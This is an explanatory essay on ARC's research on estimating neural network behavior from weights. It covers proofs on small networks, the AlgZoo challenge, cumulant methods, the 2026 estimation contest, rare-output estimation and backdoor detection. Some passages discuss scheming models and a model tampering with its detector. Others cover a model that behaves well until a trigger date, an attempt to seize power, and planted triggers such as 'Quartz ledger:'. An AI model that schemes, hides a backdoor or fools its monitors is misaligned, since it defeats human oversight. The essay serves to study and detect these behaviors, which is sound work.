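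The length limit also needs a justification, since nothing obvious stops a network from having more structure than its parameters could describe. ARC answers that such extra structure would be an "outrageous coincidence". The limit has a practical purpose too, because ARC wants a computer to learn the explanation alongside the parameters, and a much longer explanation would slow that down.

### Watching the network train

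An explanation that exists is no help to anyone who can't find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the principle, which adds two algorithms. The training algorithm T turns a random seed s (the random choices made in training) into parameters θ. An explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation π, with the limit:

Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T))

The error condition now averages over seeds as well as contexts. If E takes as long as T, producing a network and its explanation takes twice as long as producing the network alone. ARC considers that "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The big-O bound would also allow E to take 50 times as long as T, which a company might consider too long.

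In practice, E would follow the training process and build up the explanation as structure forms in the weights, partly because finished weights could in principle be disguised beyond any efficient analysis. The model might also learn things that people don't know. If it learned an unknown chemical reaction and planned to use it for harm, people checking the plan might see nothing wrong. ARC hopes that whatever a model learns will enter the explanation at the same time, so the estimated risk of catastrophe will reflect the reaction.

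Training can also produce facts about a network that would take too much computation to check afterwards. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps the one whose average output is highest by chance. E can record that this happened, but the selected network may contain no compact evidence of it. ARC therefore lets the estimator use the explanation without checking it. A check could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, which is 100 billion for the model considered earlier, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible. The accuracy guarantee instead comes from the design of E and holds on average over training runs, so it could still fail for a particular network.

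ARC has not settled what form the explanation would take, but its best guess is some kind of compression. Its example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a set of training examples. A short program containing the rules, the learning method and the random seed determines all of AlphaZero's weights, but computing the weights from that program means repeating the training. A useful explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. ARC says that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

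This departs from Olah's argument, which starts from the finished list of weights. Someone who downloads a model has the complete list, but may lack the record of training that ARC considers necessary. That record is also finite, because the code, data and random seed determine the weights, but usually only the developer has it.

### A conjecture with an undefined word

Hilton calls the matching sampling principle a "bold conjecture" and says ARC has not shown that it holds for realistic transformers. ARC's main successes so far concern networks with random weights, which have little structure to explain. Christiano writes that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that fully explaining the tiny ones in the AlgZoo collection would be a huge milestone.

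Christiano thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to a second claim, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. The history of mathematics offers some support for the second claim, since people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have also explained them by hand. However, mathematicians tend to study patterns that people can think about, and training does not select for such patterns, so the analogy may not hold in the cases that matter.

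Nobody can yet prove or disprove the principle as a whole, because "mechanistic" is still undefined. Hilton replies that ARC can confidently classify most cases, with few borderline ones, by asking whether an estimator ever generalized without finding the reason. He grants that other people can't yet check the definition. The time and error conditions are precise, though, so anyone can test whether a proposed estimator does at least as well as sampling on a given kind of network.

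On ARC's own website, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) directs readers to a series of objections by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. One of them, in Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), concerns what a limited explanation will include. If a model is scheming (behaving well in training for the sake of some hidden aim), the scheming may contribute nothing to its performance. The explanation must cover the scheming anyway, without using up its space on the many other things that contribute nothing. Matolcsi doesn't see how to do this. In a comment added in 2026, someone who had returned to ARC says the group now has much clearer answers to most such questions, or at least "much bolder" ones.

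### Inputs that nobody can define

The principle assumes that inputs are random bits. ARC points out that a generator can turn random bits into realistic inputs, and that the generator and the network can then be treated as one system. For example, a program could turn noise into pictures of animals and pass them to a classifier. But no one can write down the distribution of prompts that people will send to a language model, or deduce how often they will ask for homework help.

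ARC replies that it is safe to learn about the inputs from samples as long as the analysis of the model stays mechanistic. Training has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people and possibly to fool them, but natural inputs weren't shaped this way. Suppose a model fails on inputs above 3, and its inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean that is actually 0. The true failure rate is 0.135%. Estimating that rate by running the model on 1,000 sampled inputs gives a typical error of about 0.12 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Using the same inputs to estimate the mean, and then calculating how much of the curve lies above 3, reduces the typical error to about 0.014 points.

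The gain comes from knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. If extreme values are more common than a bell curve implies, the calculation will give a precise but wrong answer. The claim about nature doesn't cover people who write prompts to cause failures, and ARC makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. ARC says it has spent very little time on these problems, although it now regards them as a series of well-defined technical questions.

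### An estimate without a proof of absence

A successful estimator would answer frequency questions, but the SAT network shows that those answers may settle little about universal questions. An estimator that treats the 420 clauses as independent puts the network's average output at about 4 × 10^−25. If the list of clauses is the random context, this figure easily meets the error condition, because it is right on average over lists. But the estimate is the same for a list with no solution, where the true average is 0, so it can't be used to tell whether any input makes the network output 1.

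One reader of *Returning to ARC* dismissed the plan as "a bet on P=NP", meaning a bet that every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm. The reply was that the plan might well fail but has little to do with P=NP. The SAT network supports this reply, because the estimator makes its estimate without deciding whether the clauses have a solution. For the same reason, the estimator cannot certify that harmful advice is impossible.

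ARC proposes to address rare failures by changing the input distribution. Hilton explains that tiny probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when inputs change, so developers would look for distributions on which catastrophe is more likely and train the model to lower its estimated probability there. This extends the search beyond inputs that anyone has tried, but it leaves out distributions that nobody considers, and low estimates on many distributions don't prove that every input is safe.

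The estimator also would not directly answer a presence question. Christiano says that it would give a chess program a lower probability of winning in games where the program isn't trying to win, because the explanation has to capture how trying leads to wins, but it would never report that the program isn't trying. Likewise, if a model began an attempt to seize power, the estimated probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should rise sharply. That rise could serve as a warning even though nobody had identified the mechanism.

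A model that could fool the investigation would also defeat this warning. ARC proposes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for a different reason than usual. Suppose outputs normally look safe because the model gave safe advice, but one looks safe because the model tampered with the detector. The explanation should reveal the difference. ARC has mostly set this work aside, and concedes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

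### ARC's direction in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is concentrating on explanations for now. It launched a public contest in 2026 to improve its estimators for random networks, and hopes specialists in other fields will work out estimators for the kinds of computation they know best. Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically, extending the methods to real-world data, and answering questions that cannot be answered by sampling. These odds look less discouraging given that, according to the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent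 system under control. He also argues that ARC's approach is specific enough for a failure to be noticeable, and that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance the group will find out within 6 to 12 months.

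## Whether understanding costs less than checking: evidence from small networks

ARC's plan makes sense only if working out a network's behavior from its weights can take less computation than running the network on enough inputs. Researchers can compare the two fairly on small networks with few enough possible inputs to run them all, because they then know both the network's true accuracy and how much computation the full check takes. They can see how close an explanation comes to that accuracy and how much computation it saves.

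### Finding the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for such comparisons. With funding from ARC, the researchers trained 151 transformers from different random starts to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP layer. Its weights can therefore be rewritten as the tables that Elhage and colleagues described: an attention table, an output table and a direct table for the path that bypasses the head. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of sequences correctly.

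The researchers worked out how one of the networks does this and confirmed with measurements that the others work the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a number gets nearly 500 times as much attention as one that is 5 smaller. The head attends from the position of the last number, but that number hardly affects how the head divides its attention, and neither does the order of the numbers.

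They then wrote programs that read a network's weights and return a figure that its accuracy cannot fall below. A mathematical argument shows that the figure is never too high for any network of this architecture, even one the researchers have misunderstood. A wrong explanation can therefore produce a weak guarantee but not a false one. They tried 102 such methods, and three of them show the trade-off:

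| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences and uses the weights in no other way. The paper's estimate of the computation this requires may be too high. One run needs roughly 2^16 additions and multiplications, which would put the total nearer 2^40. Even then, the brute-force proof would need about 30,000 times as much computation as the cubic proof.

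The cubic proof is so named because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. It relies on the head's effect being a weighted average of entries in the output table. For example, if the network outputs 50 for both 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20, then it must also output 50 for 50, 10, 30, 20, because an average of the effects of 10 and 30 can't be worse than the worse of the two. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose those three, and for each choice the program assumes the least favorable order.

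The program saves computation, but the accuracy it guarantees is 4.6 percentage points below the average network's actual accuracy. If the network fails on one of the simpler sequences, the program counts every mixture that depends on that sequence as a failure, although the network may get many of them right. The guarantee allows for about 787,000 wrong answers, while the average network gives about 13,000.

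The sub-cubic proof avoids checking combinations of three numbers, which requires knowledge of how the network works. Suppose the largest number is 50 and the others are all 45 or less. Together, the others typically get less than 1% of the attention, so the program can assume the worst about what the output table does with them and often still prove that the answer is 50. For the direct path, it similarly finds the most harmful last number and assumes that one each time, instead of checking every pairing of largest and last number.

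Assuming the worst about two quantities separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose one quantity is 10 when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, and another is 0 when it is odd and 10 when it is even. Their sum is always 10, but their separate minimums add up to 0. The researchers knew from their analysis which quantities varied mainly with the same number, so they moved the average of one into the other before taking minimums. This use of their understanding raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

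Gross and colleagues also counted how many separate values a proof must still look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force leaves about a billion, since each of the 16.8 million sequences has 64 output scores. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 and the sub-cubic proof about 8,000. The researchers did not fully understand how the output table copies numbers, and they were correspondingly unable to shorten the part of the proof that deals with it.

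### Why unexplained errors compound

The attention table is a product of four matrices. Its main pattern, in which attention depends on a number's size, is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can save work by keeping only the main pattern and setting an upper limit on the effect of everything else. Gross and colleagues tried splitting each matrix into a main pattern and a small remainder, then assuming that the remainders combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

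Suppose, for example, that each neuron in a network adds up 100 signals, each multiplied by +0.1 or −0.1, and that each signal carries an unexplained error of size 1. If the signs of the weighted errors are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel, and the neuron's error is typically about √100 × 0.1 = 1. If the weighted errors all have the same sign, the neuron's error is 100 × 0.1 = 10. After four layers the typical error is still about 1, but the provable bound is 10,000 unless the same-sign case can be ruled out.

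Multiplying the matrices together would show how far the errors cancel. That takes little time in a network this small, but a shorter proof has to avoid such work, and nobody can simply multiply together the layers of a deep network with ReLUs between them. The direct path shows how bad a generic limit can be. It has almost no effect on the networks' answers, yet one proof that handled it without the researchers' special tricks guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.00034%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

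Among proofs of the same type, accuracy bounds tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, meaning that the dominant pattern accounted for more of the attention table. In the clearest case, however, this explained only about 41% of the variation between networks. A bound can therefore serve as a rough measure of how good an explanation is. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise fails to build up from layer to layer, and they suggest that researchers may have to settle for claims about the typical case.

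### From four numbers to twenty

The researchers chose sequences of four numbers because those were the longest on which they could run the brute-force proof. The figures below show how much computation longer sequences would need, calculated from the dimensions in their paper rather than measured in an experiment.

Each network has 8,192 parameters that don't depend on the length of the sequence, plus 32 for each position. Lengthening the sequence from four numbers to 20 raises the total by 6%, from 8,320 to 8,832. The number of possible sequences rises from 16.8 million to 64^20, or about 1.3 × 10^36, and running the network on all of them at a billion a second would take about 4 × 10^19 years. The number of operations in the cubic proof grows with the square of the length, so the proof would need 25 times as many, or about 840 million, and a laptop can do that many in about a second.

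This is the asymmetry Olah pointed to, found in a trained network and used in a proof. But the calculation covers only how much computation the proof takes, not how strong its guarantee is. When 19 other numbers can also draw attention, more sequences might fail the check, and a guaranteed accuracy of 20% would be of little use even if the proof took little computation.

### Addition, groups and circuits

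Some of the same researchers then studied networks with MLP layers, where the method of unfolding weights into tables had failed. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) examined networks that add numbers as on a clock face, starting again from zero after a fixed total. They found that the MLP layer approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the next layer adds up the areas. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such an approximation without calculating every case, so the researchers could aim for a bound whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

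Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a more general task in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, and one of their examples was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Doing one rearrangement after another is equivalent to a single rearrangement, which the network has to identify. There are only 14,400 pairs, so checking them all by brute force is easy. Their proof took about a third as long as brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for a little under half of the trained networks. Explanations from earlier research, which had seemed plausible on other evidence, gave no useful guarantee.

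A threefold reduction is much smaller than the one for finding the largest of four numbers, partly because a task with two inputs leaves little room for improvement.

These guarantees are global because each proof accounts for every permitted input, but they cover only average accuracy. The proof behind the 95.31% bound shows that the model answers correctly on every sequence that passes the program's check, and leaves open whether it does on the rest. Hadad and colleagues' 2026 proofs about circuits are stricter because they cover every input in a region, but they hold only near chosen examples. Anani and colleagues, also writing about circuits in 2026, certify which circuit a search returns, not how that circuit behaves on new inputs. Showing that a model never gives harmful advice would require a proof as strict as Hadad and colleagues' that also covers every permitted input, as Gross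 and colleagues' proofs do.

### An explanation in 40 bits

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection published in January 2026, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC offers them as a test for anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. It has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a short list of activations, called the state, that they update at each step:

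new state = ReLU(W_hh × old state + W_hi × next number)

After the network reads the last number, a third matrix, W_oh, turns the state into a score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

The simplest case that ARC describes has two numbers in the sequence and two neurons in the state, which makes 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC built a version by hand that is always right, in which every weight is +1 or −1:

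new A = ReLU(B − A + next number)

new B = ReLU(A − B − next number)

Both neurons start at 0. If the numbers are 3 and then 1, the state (A, B) becomes (3, 0) and then (0, 2). B is active at the end, so the network picks the second position, where the 1 is. If the numbers are 1 and then 3, the state becomes (1, 0) and then (2, 0), and the network picks the first position.

The trained network works in nearly the same way, with less tidy weights, and gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. To explain this error rate, ARC treats each pair as a point on a plane, which divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the network's two scores is a₀ × first number − a₁ × second number, with a₀ and a₁ both positive. In four of the wedges, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should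 be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the line where the network changes its answer is slightly tilted from the line where the two numbers are equal. The network gets the pairs between these lines wrong, and they make up about one in 2π × 2,048, or one in 13,000, of all pairs.

With ten parameters, understanding the network took a handful of operations, whereas checking it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to find the error rate.

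ARC also tests whether the explanation is complete, using a method called surprise accounting. It adds up how unlikely each fact in the explanation would have been by chance, measured in bits. A check with an even chance of passing adds 1 bit, and one with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. Anything about the network's accuracy that is still surprising after the explanation is added too. ARC then compares the total with the number of bits of optimization that went into choosing the weights, which is roughly how far training narrowed down the possibilities. If the total is no higher, the explanation relies on no more coincidences than training can account for, and ARC calls that full understanding.

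For the 10-parameter network, specifying the signs of the parameters takes 10 bits, and specifying whether each of the four weights in W_hh is above or below 1 in size takes 4. Specifying which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four wedges takes another 4, and their near-equality in the other two takes 22. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left over because the calculation is nearly exact. By comparison, running the network on 1,000 pairs and treating each right answer as a separate fact would take 1,000 bits. ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of optimization but has not measured this, so the claim of full understanding is less exact than the tally.

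### Why listing the regions stops working

ARC's explanation covers the wedges one by one. Any ReLU network divides its inputs into regions like these, with a linear formula in each, so in principle the same method works for any such network. But each further step can split every region into several smaller ones, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

Surprise accounting shows why such a list is no longer an explanation. Training can have done only as much optimization as the weights have bits, since fixing every bit is the most precise way to select a network. ARC's network for sequences of ten numbers has 432 parameters, or 13,824 bits at 32 bits each. If the number of regions only tripled with each of the eight additional numbers, the original six would become about 39,000. At one bit of surprise per region, the list would contain almost three times as much surprise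 as all the weights could justify. Compiling it would also take longer than getting a good estimate by sampling.

The problem begins with sequences of three numbers. ARC's network for these has four neurons and 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers shortened the list by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation stand for several regions. Their estimate of the network's accuracy did about as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. They think they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller one. They did use what they had learned to build a network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

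### The network with 432 parameters

The network for ten numbers has 16 neurons and an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC looked for features in this network instead of regions and could interpret five of the neurons. One approximately holds the largest number up to the previous step, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. If the sequence begins 5, 9, they hold 5 and 4 after the second step. The other three each hold the largest number seen so far minus the latest number, but two of them leave out one particular earlier number when taking the largest.

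Such "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for the task. In the sequence 5, 9, 7, leaving out the 5 or the 7 doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out the 9 lowers it to 7. This identifies 9 as the largest number and 7 as the second-largest. ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons. The trained network has 16, so it can't be a copy of that design.

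The other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC failed to match most of the trained network's neurons with those in its own design. Its descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. Gross and colleagues met the same compounding problem in a network with about 20 times as many parameters.

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences takes around 29 million multiplications and gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard a method that matched this as a major breakthrough, provided it worked on average over many such networks and not just on one by luck.

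People who took up the challenge have described more of the network. One fitted a formula to four neurons, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest arrived. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in their activations. Another found that disabling almost any neuron badly reduces accuracy, and that the state follows a spiral whose angle indicates a position in the sequence. These advances depend heavily on watching the network run. To meet the challenge, someone would have to deduce the same patterns from the weights and use them to estimate accuracy. ARC still described estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models" when it launched its public contest later in 2026.

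### Averages without a single run

Networks with random weights are easier because they have little structure to find. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) gave MLPs random weights, as developers do at the start of training, and estimated each network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution without running it on any inputs.

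The average can be computed exactly in the first layer. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output of the ReLU is the sum's standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is about 1.99 here.

Later layers are harder, because the outputs of ReLUs don't follow a bell curve and are related to one another. The researchers' method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer, made up of quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants measure how much the activations vary and how they vary together, and higher orders describe departures from a bell curve. In a wide random network these departures are small, so a program can stop at some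 order K. The mean squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width of the layers. At a width of 256, each additional order should eventually divide the error by about 256, but the summary gets much longer. A full table of third-order cumulants has 256^3, or about 16.8 million, entries, although the researchers found a more compact way to store it.

In theory, their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach an error of about ε in a network of width n, whereas sampling takes n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of n. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers and fairly small errors. It assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it leaves out constant factors that could cancel the gain at any particular width.

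The researchers therefore tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of operations. With four, they did 10 to 100 times better, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they sometimes needed less than 1/100 of the operations to reach the same error. With eight, they did worse than sampling once the program tracked fourth-order cumulants.

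The method did especially well on rare events, such as an output above a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30%. A sample of 5,695 runs would miss such an event 99% of the time.

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem of compounding errors by giving up certainty. Gross and colleagues had to allow for the possibility that errors line up, whereas Wu and colleagues average the error over random choices of weights, in which errors rarely line up. Their estimate is therefore usually good, but it comes with no guarantee for any particular network. Training also selects weights for what they do together, so an average over random weights may be a poor guide to a trained network.

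ARC accepts that the method depends on random weights. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and the program would have to be told which ones to track. ARC expects that supplying this information as a network trains will be much harder than the work done so far. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network twice as wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates get worse as the weights become less random.

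The method saves arithmetic operations, but on actual hardware it is often slower than sampling. Most of the running time goes on operations that make up a small part of the count. The researchers expect better programming to solve this.

### Thirty-two layers

Depth is a more serious obstacle. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. If it follows this formula, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 8 when K is 3 and by 16 when K is 4. The first phase of ARC's contest used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. That is eight times the depth at which the method had done well, so the formula gives an error 512 times as large when K is 3.

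The contest allowed any method, and contestants found sampling hard to beat at this depth. Liston reports in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers* that an analytic calculation accumulated too much error over all 32 layers. Replacing its final answer with an average over 6,144 inputs reduced the contest score by 38% (lower is better). Liston then used the analytic calculation to correct the sampling. If the calculation gives the true average at a middle layer, the difference between that and the sample's average shows how unrepresentative the sample is, and one can subtract part of the resulting error from the final result.

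Liston's tests also show that the calculation becomes less accurate in later layers. The correction removed 7% of the error at layer 13 but less than 2% at layer 24. With a nearly exact average at layer 24, which took far too much sampling to be usable in the contest, it would have removed 45%. The later layer contained more useful information, but the analytic calculation was no longer accurate enough there to use it. Liston's final entry added a small trained network to improve the calculation at layer 22.

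*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's digest written with the help of a language model, reports that other entries took a similar approach. Many of the strongest published methods ran the network on carefully arranged inputs and used the weights to reduce computation, for instance by skipping neurons that almost never activate. One purely mechanistic entry reduced the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%, but its error was nearly eight times that of well-arranged sampling on the same networks. The evidence is incomplete because most contestants published nothing. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the forum post that the digest updates, mentions one contestant who found 864 entries that scored better than the contestant's own, nearly all of them undocumented.

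Wider and shallower networks suit the mechanistic approach better. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the new networks have a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16. Their depth-to-width ratio is 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports ranking about tenth in this phase with a version of ARC's third-order method. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, after which AIcrowd will decide the final ranking on networks that no contestant has seen.

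## Whether rare behavior can be found without the input that triggers it

ARC's contest is about estimating averages, which sampling does well. Rare behavior is much harder to sample. If a behavior appears on one input in N, a test of n random inputs misses it with a probability of about e^(−n/N), so a million questions would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-billion phrase. But the weights already contain the cause of the behavior, so someone who could read them might find it without running the inputs that trigger it. Rare behavior is the practical test of the dispute because it is where inspection could add most to testing.

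A combination lock with six ten-digit dials has a million settings, and only one opens it. Someone who tries 1,000 settings has a one in a thousand chance of opening the lock. Someone who removes the back plate sees six wheels, each with a notch that must line up with the others for the lock to open. She has to examine only 6 × 10 = 60 positions. A seventh dial would multiply the number of settings by ten but add only ten positions to examine. If one wheel has no notch, she can see that no setting opens the lock. With the plate on, she could learn this only by trying all million settings.

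Now suppose an electronic lock scrambles the six digits into another six-digit number and opens if the result is 000000. If the scrambling is a good hash function (a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse), even someone who knows every step of it has no faster way to find a setting that opens the lock than trying them in turn. She can treat the scrambled numbers as random and estimate that one setting in a million opens the lock. As with the SAT network, this estimate doesn't show whether a particular lock can open, and about 37% of such locks have no setting that works.

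### Estimating events too rare to sample

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces an output that is too rare to measure by sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried it on language models with one, two and four layers. Each input was a string of 21 to 34 tokens from one of eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text, with most tokens drawn independently at random. The rare event was a particular token receiving the highest score as the next token.

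To measure the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They picked up to 256 target tokens per source, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 runs. At that limit, plain sampling would miss the most common targets about half the time and the rarest ones 99.99% of the time.

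Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target, using importance sampling. Suppose the target appears exactly when the input contains a certain word, which happens once in a million inputs. A tester who puts the word into half of her inputs will see the target half the time. She has made such inputs 500,000 times as common as they normally are, so she divides one half by 500,000 and gets one in a million. The simpler search estimates how much each token raises the target's score and draws helpful tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other repeatedly changes one token of an input, so it can find tokens that produce the target only in combination.

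Two other methods extrapolate from activations. The better one runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records the activations just before the final scores. It splits each record into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Its estimate is the share of these that would produce the target, which is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. The cruder method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

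Average errors, where lower is better, were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (best constant guess) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Fitted bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, one change at a time | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The error for one target is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.40, and one ten times too low has an error of 6.70. Even the best method on the four-layer model did slightly worse than a method would if its estimates were always ten times too high.

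### What this means for each side

Searching for inputs worked best, which people who doubt that weights can replace testing can cite as evidence. The better search's lead over recombined activations also grew with model size, from 0.33 to 0.68. But the searches also use the weights, to calculate which tokens are worth trying. Hilton calls the division between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't "a little bit arbitrary".

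The study also did not test whether rare behavior can be found by reading a network's mechanisms. The recombination method uses activations from the end of the network and does not model how earlier layers produced them. It improved with many more samples but leveled off while still worse than the searches, so the assumption of independence was limiting it. Methods that never run the network have estimated rare events only in networks with random weights.

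Defenders of inspection can reply that recombination gave useful probability estimates for tokens that usually appeared in none of its runs. It could therefore estimate how likely a rare behavior was without an input that triggers it. A search that finds no such input can only return 0, as it would for a longer version of the electronic lock. Wu and Hilton make the same point about SHA-256, a widely used hash function. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate.

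Later work has made the ranking less certain. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested a new activation method on the same models and inputs. The method starts with a population of activation records, keeps those in which the target comes closest to scoring highest, makes slightly shifted copies of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If half the population survives each round and the target scores highest after 20 rounds, the estimate is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

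When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. The searches often returned 0 for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates, including these zeros, with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, recombination did better than the new method because its estimates tend to be too high. Another weakness of the new method is that some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible input.

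Both studies use random strings as inputs and a single token as the output, which a developer could block. A harder case is Hilton's example of a model that behaves well until 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but the model might detect inconsistencies elsewhere in the text. He suggests randomizing the details testers can't predict, such as the president's name, in the hope that some combination is convincing. If ten details each have 100 possible values and only one combination triggers the bad behavior, it appears on one input in 10^20. The rarest events in the two studies were 100 billion times as common.

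### Forecasting from samples

Developers can also extrapolate from tests. A model's replies to the same request vary, so a request that it refuses today may succeed on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of requests usually rises as the set grows, and they found that it does so in a regular way.

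Suppose the worst of 100 requests, meaning the one most likely to trigger the behavior, triggers it once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 triggers it once in 100. The number of zeros has halved, from four to two. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will trigger the behavior once in ten attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in three. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

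The method was tested on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, whereas deployed models receive billions of requests a day.

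The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their requests to the model, and they warn that a test set may be too small to show how the extremes behave.

The forecast would fail on a secret trigger for a related reason. It depends on requests that nearly produce the behavior. If a model gives harmful advice whenever a certain phrase appears and almost never otherwise, the ten riskiest requests without the phrase give no information about how the model responds when the phrase is present.

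### Reading a planted trigger from weight changes

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The test models had learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly, but to agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested when a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. That phrase is four tokens long, and the vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10^18 phrases of that length.

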